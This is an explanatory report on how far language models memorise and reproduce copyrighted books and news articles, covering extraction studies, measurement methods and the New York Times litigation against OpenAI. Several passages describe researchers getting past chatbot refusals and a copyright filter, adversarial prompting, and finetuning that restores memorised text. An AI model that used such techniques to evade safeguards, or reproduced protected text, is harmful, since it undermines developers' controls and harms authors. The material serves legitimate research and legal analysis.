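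*Sandman Slim*, with coverage of 0.43 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, is much closer to the typical book. Coverage was below 2 per cent for 126 of the 200 books, and the median was about 1.2 per cent. Even these small figures can overstate how much of an author's writing the model holds. David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* had coverage of 2.9 per cent, but the researchers extracted little from it besides the copyright notice.

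At the other end, 15 books had coverage of at least 50 per cent. Six of them are out of copyright in the United States: *Pride and Prejudice*, *Frankenstein*, *On Liberty*, *Ulysses*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Winnie-the-Pooh*. The other nine are four Harry Potter novels, *The Hobbit*, *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Waiting for Godot*. All 15 are famous, and people have quoted and copied them many times online, which fits the GPT-Neo finding that models memorise repeated text far more often.

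The proportion of 15 in 200 does not apply to Books3 as a whole, because the researchers drew only 100 of the books at random. They chose the other 100 themselves, and they added bestsellers after early results showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some very popular books. To estimate an average across the collection, they drew three random samples of 40,000 passages each. In Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6 per cent of these passages reached the threshold, the highest rate among the models in that test.

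For books between the extremes, the length of the prompt matters a great deal. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes, which are about 600 words long. Almost none of Junot Díaz's *This Is How You Lose Her* could be extracted even with the longer prefixes, which suggests that extra text in the prompt helps a model reproduce a passage only if it has memorised it.

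### Models of the same size, trained differently

Several of the models tested have 65 to 72 billion parameters, so their coverage of any given book would be similar if size alone determined memorisation. The table gives coverage at the 0.1 per cent threshold.

| Book | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 36.4% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 58.2% |
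| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 67.3% | 71.2% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 30.6% |
| *Ulysses* | 1.6% | 10.1% | 76.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 10.8% | 49.1% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| *Beloved* | 1.9% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

(The 81.2 per cent for *Nineteen Eighty-Four* amounts to practically the entire novel, because the file in Books3 also contains a foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorised.)

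Llama 3.1 70B has only 8 per cent more parameters than Llama 1 65B, yet its coverage of the first Harry Potter book is nearly three times as high, and its coverage of *Ulysses* is almost fifty times as high. The difference in size therefore cannot explain why Llama 1 memorised so much less of the Harry Potter book. The 70B model's capacity was still necessary for memorising the novel, because the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with the same training, had coverage of only 2.6 per cent.

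Training length might explain some of the differences between the models. Meta trained Llama 1 65B on about 1.4 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion. Extra text alone ought to reduce the share of any one book that a model memorises, as the OLMo 3 results suggest it does for training text in general. Famous novels may be an exception, because a larger collection of web pages also contains more quotations, excerpts and pirated copies of them. Adding LibGen could also have brought in more whole copies of books that were already in Books3. Cooper and colleagues attribute the differences to training choices, but their experiments cannot separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more copies.

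Some evidence suggests that, for a widely quoted book, scattered excerpts can contribute more to memorisation than a copy of the complete text. Phi 4, with 14 billion parameters, reached 1.7 per cent coverage of the Harry Potter book without having trained on the whole novel, and the researchers found each passage it completed on at least three web pages. Pythia 12B had trained on Books3, which includes the novel, but reached only 0.4 per cent.

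These results also limit what an author can infer about a developer's training data. The passages of *Beloved* that Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V1 and Google's Gemma 2 had memorised are quoted all over the internet, so they do not prove that the developers trained on the novel. A lack of extractable text also does not show that a developer left a book out, since Llama 3.1 70B trained on Books3 and most of the Books3 titles in the test are hardly extractable from it.

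### Copies with small differences

The coverage figures count only exact suffixes, so they miss near-verbatim copies like those in the earlier example from *Gatsby*.

There are too many acceptable versions of a passage to add up all their probabilities. If a near-verbatim copy may differ from the original in at most two of its 50 tokens, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion different suffixes qualify. Estimating the combined probability by sampling also takes a lot of computation. If that probability is 1 per cent, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one acceptable version. If it is 0.1 per cent, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

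In their 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues exploit the fact that almost all of the trillion versions are wildly improbable. Their method, decoding-constrained beam search, looks only for the probable ones:

1. Start with the prefix and extend it by each of the 40 tokens that the sampling rule allows, recording the probability of each.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations so far.
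3. Extend each of these 20 by its own 40 allowed tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long. At the last step, keep all 800 candidates.
5. Discard every candidate that differs from the book by more than a fixed number of edits, where an edit is one inserted, deleted or replaced token. Add up the probabilities of the rest.

Ordinary beam search scores continuations by the model's raw probabilities. This version uses the probabilities under the sampling rule, so the total is the chance that a user sampling that way would receive one of the copies on the list. That total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of receiving any acceptable copy, because the search may have dropped others along the way. Some variants save time by also dropping candidates during the search once they contain too many edits.

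Cooper and colleagues compared the method with drawing 10,000 samples, using a *Gatsby* passage and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The search put the probability of generating the passage with up to five edits at no less than about 1 per cent. This was 89 per cent of the sampling estimate, and the search took about as much computation as generating 20 samples. On the Wikipedia test described earlier, it found 1.8 times as many extractable passages as the exact method. Some passages had an exact probability of zero but a near-verbatim probability above 85 per cent, a gap that a single token outside the top 40 can produce.

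The Wikipedia result suggests that the typical book's 1 per cent is too low, but it can't be used to correct the Books3 figures because the model and the text are both different. The expected number of attempts also understates how easily the model reproduces text. In a note to the latest version of the Books3 study, Cooper and colleagues report that beam search can often produce a near-verbatim copy in a single try from passages whose exact suffix would take about a thousand attempts.

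The choice of test can affect the result more than the choice between counting exact and near-verbatim copies. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* is 10.1 per cent at the 0.1 per cent threshold, about a seventh of the memorised share found in the later comparison with unseen text.

### One book, the average book and the class action

Both sides in the lawsuits can cite these measurements. Authors have described language models as copying machines that store their works, and the recovered Harry Potter novel is a very strong example. Developers have said that models contain only statistical correlations and that memorisation is a rare bug. They can cite the 0.6 per cent average, the 126 books with coverage below 2 per cent, and the low coverage of books by two authors who sued Meta, which was 0.43 per cent for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* and 0.63 per cent for Sarah Silverman's *The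 Bedwetter*.

The developers' average is accurate, but it is a weak answer to an individual claim. If J. K. Rowling sued over her own novels, it would be no defence that the same model had memorised almost nothing of another book. Even if only 0.6 per cent of Books3 is extractable, that is as much text as about 1,200 complete books, although some of it is copyright notices and some comes from books that are out of copyright. Kadrey could not rely on the memorisation of Rowling's novels, because he would have to show that a model had memorised a substantial part of *Sandman Slim*, and none of the 14 models came close.

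The developers' stronger argument is about how the models are used. In 2015 a federal appeals court held in *Authors Guild v. Google* that Google could scan books for a search service that displayed only short snippets. It also rejected the argument that hackers might steal the full texts from Google's database. Cooper and colleagues think the Llama results make that precedent harder for developers to rely on, since anyone who downloads the model can recover parts of some books. They also think people are unlikely to do this, because there are easier ways to pirate a novel. Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. The first Harry Potter book would probably meet that test in Llama 3.1 70B, and *Sandman Slim* would not. For *Beloved*, the answer could depend on whether the court considered a prompt of 50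 tokens or one of 800.

Many of the pending suits are class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. US courts allow this only if the members share common questions of law or fact and have suffered the same kind of injury. Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorisation will usually fail that requirement, because the amount memorised varies by model and by book, even among books by the same author. In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was 14.3 per cent for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9 per cent for his novel *The Water Dancer* and zero for his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

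This objection seems right for a class of all authors in Books3, but it may not rule out a narrower one. The procedure is the same for every title, so a court could in principle define a class by the results, for instance all in-copyright books with coverage above 10 per cent. The computing is affordable for a large case. Running Coates's essay collection through Llama 3.1 70B took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, and at that speed 1,000 processors could test all of Books3 in about seven weeks. Agreeing on a threshold and a prefix length would be harder, since using a prefix of 50 rather than 800 tokens could change whether Morrison's estate was in the class. Lawyers would also need the model's token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but the owner of a closed model would have to hand them over.

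Claims about how a developer obtained its books are much easier to group into a class action. In July 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* certified a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Those owners only had to show that a title was among the downloaded files, not how much of it Claude had memorised.

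## Four commercial chatbots: long passages of books despite safeguards

Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually reveal token probabilities, so researchers have to rely on the text the models return. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, were the first to recover training text from ChatGPT at scale. In ordinary use the model, GPT-3.5, appeared to have memorised almost nothing. In July 2023 the researchers found a way to make it stop behaving like a chat assistant, and memorised passages then appeared 150 times as often. They compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens, and recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, and reported that the flaw affected no other commercial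 model they had tested. In follow-up work published in 2025, as Cooper recounts, members of the group finetuned ChatGPT (trained it further on new examples) and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The longest exact passage from the 2023 attack was just over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, so it remained unclear whether a commercial chatbot would return a whole book.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether four models would reproduce books: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The tests ran between mid-August and mid-September 2025 and covered thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. The researchers picked most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the sample favours the books most likely to be reproduced.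 For each book, they supplied only a sentence or two from the beginning, and the models generated everything after that.

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request to continue the text. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to evade their safeguards. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text also interrupted some early Gemini runs until the researchers found a way past it. As a control, they tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. None of the models could continue its opening. The only older book that none of them would continue was Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*.

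### How near-verbatim recall is counted

Ahmed and colleagues measure near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that a model returns in long matching passages, in the same order as the book. They compute it as follows:

1. Remove superficial differences, such as capitals and styles of quotation mark, and split both texts into words.
2. Find the longest run of words that appears in both texts, then repeat the search in the text before it and the text after it. This gives a list of exact matches in the order of the book.
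3. Join neighbouring matches if at most two unmatched words separate them in either text and the two gaps differ in length by at most one word. Discard anything shorter than 20 words.
4. Join the remaining matches in the same way, now allowing gaps of up to ten words that differ by at most three. Discard anything shorter than 100 words.
5. Add up the matched words, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

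Suppose a model copies 60 words, changes one word, copies 45 more, leaves out three words and copies another 20. Step 3 joins the 60 and the 45 into a match of 105 words. The three-word gap is too wide for step 3 but not for step 4, so the final match is 125 words. If the model had copied 30 words at the start instead of 60, the total would have been 95, and none of the passage would have counted.

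The 100-word minimum is far above the usual 37 words, so the measure almost never counts a chance match. However, it misses some real copying, including passages that the model returns out of order. A low score is also hard to interpret because each figure comes from a single run, and a model that departs from the text in chapter two may never reach chapter ten, even if it has memorised that chapter perfectly.

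### What each model returned

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost is what the researchers paid to generate the text once a model had begun to continue the book.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
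| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

(The detailed figures in the paper's appendix are slightly lower, for example 92.3 per cent for Claude.)

For most other books the models returned much less. These figures come from the appendix:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not run |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
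| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Claude therefore returned almost all of two novels that are still in copyright, the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Its copies had flaws, such as long repeated passages in *The Great Gatsby*. Grok returned only 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words.

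The columns are not a ranking, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the best result they saw. They warn against concluding that Claude memorises more than the others. They chose Gemini's settings by trying several on the first Harry Potter book, which may partly explain why Gemini did so much better on that book than on any other. Different settings returned more text for some of the other books.

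The models also wrote thousands of words that do not count as extraction but keep a book's characters, plot and themes. In GPT-4.1's version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, the same doomed young knight meets the same pale creatures in the snow, but the sentences are different. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure this text systematically, but it may matter to a court that tests for substantial similarity.

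### Why GPT-4.1 returned so little

GPT-4.1 always eventually refused to continue, usually by the end of the first chapter. Its last reply on the Harry Potter book before the refusal was "That is the end of Chapter One." The other three models almost never refused after they had started. Grok refused once, partway through *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

By the paper's word counts, 74 per cent of the 4,315 words GPT-4.1 generated for the Harry Potter book belonged to long matches, compared with 80 per cent for Gemini and 79 per cent for Grok. Until it stopped, GPT-4.1's output therefore matched the novel nearly as closely as theirs did. Its refusal to continue, rather than not knowing the text, accounts for most of the gap between 4 and 70 per cent in how much of the book was reproduced.

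Refusal does not explain every low score. GPT-4.1 generated 4,219 words for *A Game of Thrones*, but only 5 per cent of them matched the book, so it had departed from Martin's wording well before it stopped.

The researchers recovered more text from GPT-4.1 in a more intensive test, where they supplied the first sentence of every chapter. The model also refused inconsistently. In an informal trial, ChatGPT's website returned the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers could not reliably get through the programming interface. The 4 per cent figure therefore mainly measures OpenAI's safeguards. The model's parameters contain at least that much, and probably far more.

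### Finetuned models and held-out books

Safeguards of this kind come from training a model to refuse, and further training can weaken them. OpenAI and Google sell finetuning as a service, and DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters for anyone to adapt. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a creative-writing task, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. None of these books were in the finetuning data. For 30 of them, they finetuned the models on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they used only books by the novelist Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the 51. The prompts described what happens in a passage without supplying its text.

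The paper reports that the finetuned models reproduced up to 85–90 per cent of a held-out book, with single exact passages of more than 460 words. Before finetuning, GPT-4o returned no exact passage longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books. In a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, finetuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as finetuning on Murakami's, while machine-written children's stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues infer that finetuning on real literary prose reactivates text that the models memorised in their original training.

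The 85–90 per cent figure is not comparable with near-verbatim recall, and it is the weakest number in the paper. It counts five-word matches and pools them from 100 outputs per passage, regardless of order. Cooper, who co-wrote the competing study by Ahmed and colleagues, objects to the short matches and also to the prompts. They gave the models names, events and sometimes phrases from the passage, so a capable writer could rebuild some of the author's word sequences from the prompt alone. He also points out that the paper reports coverage of 20 to 51 per cent in 24 of the 243 pairings of a book with a model, although no single output in those pairings contained a matching passage longer than 20 words.

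The current version of the paper answers part of this by sorting the covered words according to the length of the match they belong to. In the Murakami experiment, the average coverage was 48.5 per cent. Matches of five to nine words supplied 76.6 per cent of that, and matches of 50 words or more supplied 5.6 per cent. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough figure for the part of a typical book that came out in long passages:

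0.485 × 0.056 ≈ 0.027, or just under 3 per cent.

In the most extreme cases, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6 per cent of *The Hunger Games* in passages of at least 50 words. The distribution resembles the one for Llama 3.1.

To see how high the measure goes by chance, Liu and colleagues also scored text that models had generated for one book against an unrelated book. The average was 11.1 per cent, well below the results for the right book. But the prompts used to generate that text revealed nothing about the unrelated book, so this check can't settle the objection about prompts. In another check, they found almost no correlation between how much of a passage its summary revealed and how long a passage the model reproduced. This suggests that the prompts don't explain the long matches, but they might still explain the short ones. Cooper would prefer to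 test the entire procedure on books published after the models were trained, which the paper does not do.

### Three models, the same passages

The three models came from different companies, yet they reproduced much the same text. Books with high coverage in one model had high coverage in the others, with a correlation of at least 0.90 for every pair. The models also reproduced many of the same individual words. Repeated outputs from a single model do not cover exactly the same words, so Liu and colleagues used the agreement between those outputs as a ceiling. Agreement between different models reached 90 to 97 per cent of that ceiling.

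The obvious explanation is that the companies trained on the same books. Of the 81 titles, 80 appear in Books3 or LibGen, the pirate collections that Meta used. Liu and colleagues also searched for the longest reproduced passages in two collections of web text totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90 per cent of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match there. They treat this as circumstantial evidence that some models were trained on complete pirated copies.

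The evidence for that last step is thin, because most of the long passages were on the open web in some form. Only about 13 per cent were still missing once the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation. The models also memorised famous books most, which is what quotation and copying online would produce. All three models received the same summaries, so the prompts could explain some of their agreement on short matches, but shared training text remains by far the best explanation for the long ones.

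### Parameters and ordinary use

A passage of several hundred words must have come from the model if the prompt was a summary half as long. Finetuning on Murakami could not have added other authors' text, so the parameters already encoded it before finetuning. Claude also reproduced near-complete novels when given only their opening lines, which supports the same conclusion.

Liu and colleagues could measure the effect directly in Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the model both before and after training it to act as an assistant. Coverage of the tested books reached 92 per cent before that training and fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent after it. Finetuning raised it again to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. This is the same loose measure, but changes this large are hard to attribute to chance. Training a model to refuse evidently leaves most of the memorised text in place.

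These results are hard to reconcile with what developers have told regulators. In 2023 OpenAI told the U.S. Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar claim. Whether an encoded passage is legally a copy is a separate question, and *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that many technical studies conflate the two. Lemley told The Atlantic for *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) that he was unsure whether a model contains a book or instructions for making a copy on request.

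The experiments are much less informative about ordinary use, because the researchers targeted famous books and, with Claude and GPT-4.1, had to defeat safeguards first. Extracting Harry Potter from Claude cost about $120, many times the price of the paperback. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers could use such outputs to avoid a paywall. Cooper replies that Liu's procedure returns scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without already owning the book, and estimates that it cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 for each of the 81 books.

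That reply answers the finetuning results better than it answers the results for Gemini and Grok, which returned 70 to 77 per cent of a novel for less than $10 without any initial attempt to evade their safeguards. A reader would still be missing about a quarter of the story, but a judge weighing harm to the market might not give the missing text much weight. The *New York Times* litigation has taken up the separate question of how often people receive copied text in real conversations.

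### How the developers responded

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days before publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. On 29 November the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's chat interface, though they do not attribute this to their findings. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

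All four companies have since released newer models. The percentages from 2025 cannot be assumed to apply to them, because training data, refusals and output filters change between versions. Even for the original four models, the researchers warn that their results may be difficult to reproduce because commercial systems change over time.

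## The New York Times and other publishers v. OpenAI: how often users receive copied text

To weigh the harm to a publisher, a judge needs to know how much copied text ordinary users receive. The experiments on famous books were not designed to measure that. The lawsuits by the *New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft have produced some evidence, because the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million real conversations. Experts for both sides found very few copied passages in them, but the publishers say the conversations are not a fair sample.

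### From the complaint to summary judgment

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. Exhibit J of the complaint collected examples of OpenAI's models reproducing Times articles. The exhibit was good evidence that the models had memorised some of the paper's journalism, but it did not show how often anyone outside the lawsuit received such text. In January 2024 OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug".

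Four more groups of publishers brought similar suits: the *Daily News* and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and the digital publisher Ziff Davis. Together the five groups assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Judge Sidney Stein hears their cases in Manhattan alongside a suit by book authors, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. The models at issue, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, are all several generations old.

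On 4 September 2026 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available when the important facts are not in dispute. The publishers filed their own motion, limited to training, and each side answered the other on 23 October. Rijo reported on 2 November that the judge had yet to decide. The publishers' motion for sanctions over OpenAI's handling of the chat logs has also been pending since July. No order barring the sample seems to have been in force by late October, because OpenAI's brief of 23 October still relied on it, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on a website that follows these cases for authors.

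### Copied passages in real conversations

An expert hired by OpenAI searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation. The publishers' experts ran their own searches. The rates in the table come from OpenAI's motion in the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and the last column converts them.

| Whose expert searched | Reported rate | Equivalent per billion |
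|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| The Times and the *Daily News* group | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 20 |

The publishers' rates are all lower than OpenAI's, probably because each expert searched only for the client's own articles. If so, the four rates should be added together, and they come to about 1,400 per billion. The sum is rough because the rates are not all measured against the same total. One conversation in 20 million is 0.000005 per cent, which is more than The Intercept's entire rate, so that expert must have counted individual replies or searched a larger set of logs. Still, the two sides roughly agree on how much copied text the logs contain.

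### What 24 in 20 million implies

The arithmetic for OpenAI's figure is

24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0000012, or 1,200 per billion conversations.

OpenAI says it has more than a billion users. If each had one conversation a week, the rate would mean about 62,000 copied passages a year.

Chance alone could have made the count somewhat higher or lower. The number of rare, independent events in a sample typically varies by about its square root, here √24 ≈ 4.9, and the 95 per cent range is 15 to 36 instances, or about 770 to 1,790 per billion. The publishers had originally asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which at the same rate would have contained about 144 instances and narrowed the range to between 1,000 and 1,400 per billion. The sample is therefore large enough to give the right order of magnitude, provided that OpenAI drew it fairly, because the range accounts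 only for random error and not for bias.

The rate is a poor measure of regurgitation in general. It covers only the plaintiffs' works, so a reply that copied the *Washington Post* or a cookery blog would not count. It also divides by all conversations, including those about homework, recipes and code. If one conversation in 10,000 asked for the text of a plaintiff's article, the sample would contain 2,000 such requests, and 24 copies would be 1.2 per cent of them. That percentage would be more relevant to a publisher who fears that readers are using ChatGPT to get its articles.

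The count also depends on how long a match has to be. The clearest example is the book authors' case, where OpenAI (2026) gave match lengths in its parallel motion. OpenAI's expert searched the 95 million replies in the same 20 million conversations for text from 212 books and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, and the other two were 67 and 122 words long.

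| Minimum length | Instances | Per billion conversations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted by OpenAI's expert | 14 | 700 | 380–1,170 |
| 37 words, the usual research minimum | 2 | 100 | 12–360 |
| 100 words | 1 | 50 | 1–280 |

Using the research minimum instead of the expert's count cuts the rate by a factor of seven. OpenAI says the longest verbatim matches in the news cases are 29 and 43 words. If those are the two longest from all the searches, only one passage reaches 37 words. A looser rule would raise the count, but it would start to include stock phrases and chance matches.

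### The dispute over the sample

In 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content. The publishers accepted 20 million conversations as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the full set, but Judge Wang ordered it to, and Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026. The publishers complained about the result in their sanctions motion of 9 July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

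The publishers' first complaint is that conversations are missing. They say that after the Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and compressed tens of billions more into a form that nobody could search. The deletions continued after 13 May 2025, when Judge Wang ordered the company to preserve its logs. As a result, more than a million of the conversations the publishers had selected no longer existed, and OpenAI substituted others. It replaced a further 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10 per cent of the sample, although the numbers they itemise add up to nearer 9.

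Replacing a tenth of a sample can't by itself greatly reduce the number of instances found, unless the lost conversations were very unusual. If all 24 instances came from the 18 million original conversations, the two million missing ones would need to have contained 216 for the complete sample to have held ten times as many. That is about 80 times the rate in the rest. The publishers' expert says the losses and replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. That would matter a good deal for claims about fetched articles, which are a separate part of the case, but much less for claims about text recalled from the model's parameters.

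The wider deletions, which included conversations that users had chosen to delete or not to save, are harder to assess. People who use a chatbot to read paywalled articles might be more likely than most to leave no record, but nobody can now check. OpenAI also kept almost no logs from its programming interface, through which other companies' software uses the models, so the sample covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT.

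Redaction could have hidden copied text even in the conversations that survived. The sample OpenAI first produced, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool to protect users' privacy. Judge Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs, which gives an average of over 1,200 redactions each, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, that version still blanked out many of their names and web domains. News reports contain many names, and redacting one in the middle of a copied paragraph splits a 45-word match into two shorter ones that a search may miss. If the experts worked from this version, their counts are probably too low, by an amount that depends on how their software treated the blanks.

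The publishers' most serious charge is that OpenAI could search its logs all along. OpenAI's corporate witness testified in April 2026 that the company had compiled two earlier collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, with identifying details already removed. Both were part of Project Giraffe, an internal programme that tested for regurgitation. After a long dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to produce the larger collection. In May 2026 OpenAI replied that the publishers had been able to inspect this collection since April 2025, and that it added nothing because its logs came from the same body of conversations as the sample.

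The book authors' evidence gives some support to that last point. Their side searched 108 million conversations, exactly the sum of 20, 78 and 10 million, so the search presumably included the earlier logs. It found 31 instances, or about 290 per billion, compared with OpenAI's figure of 700 per billion for the same books. The two experts used different methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But if the 20 million conversations had badly understated the copying of books, the rate in the larger set should have been higher, not lower.

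The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample. They also want it to treat as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work, and to instruct the jury accordingly. Federal rules let a judge presume that lost data was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. Barring the sample is a milder step, which the rules allow when the loss has harmed the other side's case, even without that intent. It would leave Judge Stein without OpenAI's best figure and without any figure that supports the publishers.

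### Prompting the models for copies

Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the usual rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size, the true share of articles the models would regurgitate in response to such prompts could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent. That would be about 45,000 of 10.8 million works.

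In a second study, the same expert took one article from each of 19 outlets and used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts, which are written to defeat a model's safeguards. The prompts extracted an average of 2.3 per cent of each article. Nineteen articles are too few to reliably include heavily memorised ones. If 2.6 per cent of the publishers' articles were extractable, a random sample of 19 would include none of them about 60 per cent of the time.

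Experts for the Times, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models that OpenAI has never released and some with settings that ChatGPT does not offer. They obtained partial copies of less than 2.6 per cent of those publishers' works. On average, they recovered under 4.4 per cent of the text of each copied work, or fewer than 44 words of a 1,000-word article.

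OpenAI presents these figures as proof that even extreme effort yields little copied text. The averages are low, and the earlier experiments on books suggest why. Models memorise text that appears many times in their training data, but two-thirds of the Times's works in the suit date from before 1981, and old court reports and sports results have seldom been copied around the web. An average over such an archive is a poor guide to how often models reproduce the articles that people do quote and repost. And 2.6 per cent of 10.8 million works would still be about 280,000 articles.

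The authors' expert similarly fed the models passages from the plaintiffs' books and asked them to continue word for word. Roughly 28,000 of 5.3 million attempts succeeded, or about 0.5 per cent. Only three of the copied passages were longer than 300 words, and all three came from George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The longest was 1,899 words, or 0.62 per cent of the novel. OpenAI points out that the same passage is in Amazon's free sample. These results fit the earlier finding that most of a typical book can't be extracted, but long passages from a few famous ones can.

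### Whether copied output counts against training

The publishers' main claim is that OpenAI infringed their copyright by training on their articles. It isn't obvious that ChatGPT's later output should affect whether the training was infringement, and the outside briefs disagree about this.

On 1 September 2026 the US government told the court that training on copyrighted text is fair use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, under which judges assess each use of a work separately because copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The government therefore addresses only training. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, explains that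 a reply that copies an article is a different use, with no bearing on whether training was fair. If Judge Stein agrees, the chat-log counts hardly matter to the main claim. The government is an interested party, since it wants the United States to keep its lead in AI and fears that licence fees would leave only the largest companies able to train models.

Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to a Senate committee, thinks that even training a model might fail the fair use test if the model routinely reproduces text from its training data, because its developer put too few guardrails in place. This concession carries some weight because a professor of the same name, Ed Lee, is among those who later filed in support of fair use in this case.

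*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that a court should judge how transformative a model is by its outputs under realistic conditions. Sag, who teaches law at Emory University, filed it as an amicus, meaning someone who is not a party to the case. In his view, copying that never communicates the author's expression to a new audience is fair unless it does significant harm to the market. His test favours OpenAI on this evidence because, under it, 24 passages in 20 million conversations count for more than anything that 250 million specialised prompts brought out. The test would also count against a developer whose ordinary users did receive copies. OpenAI listed the brief among 20 backing fair use, although the brief states that it supports neither party.

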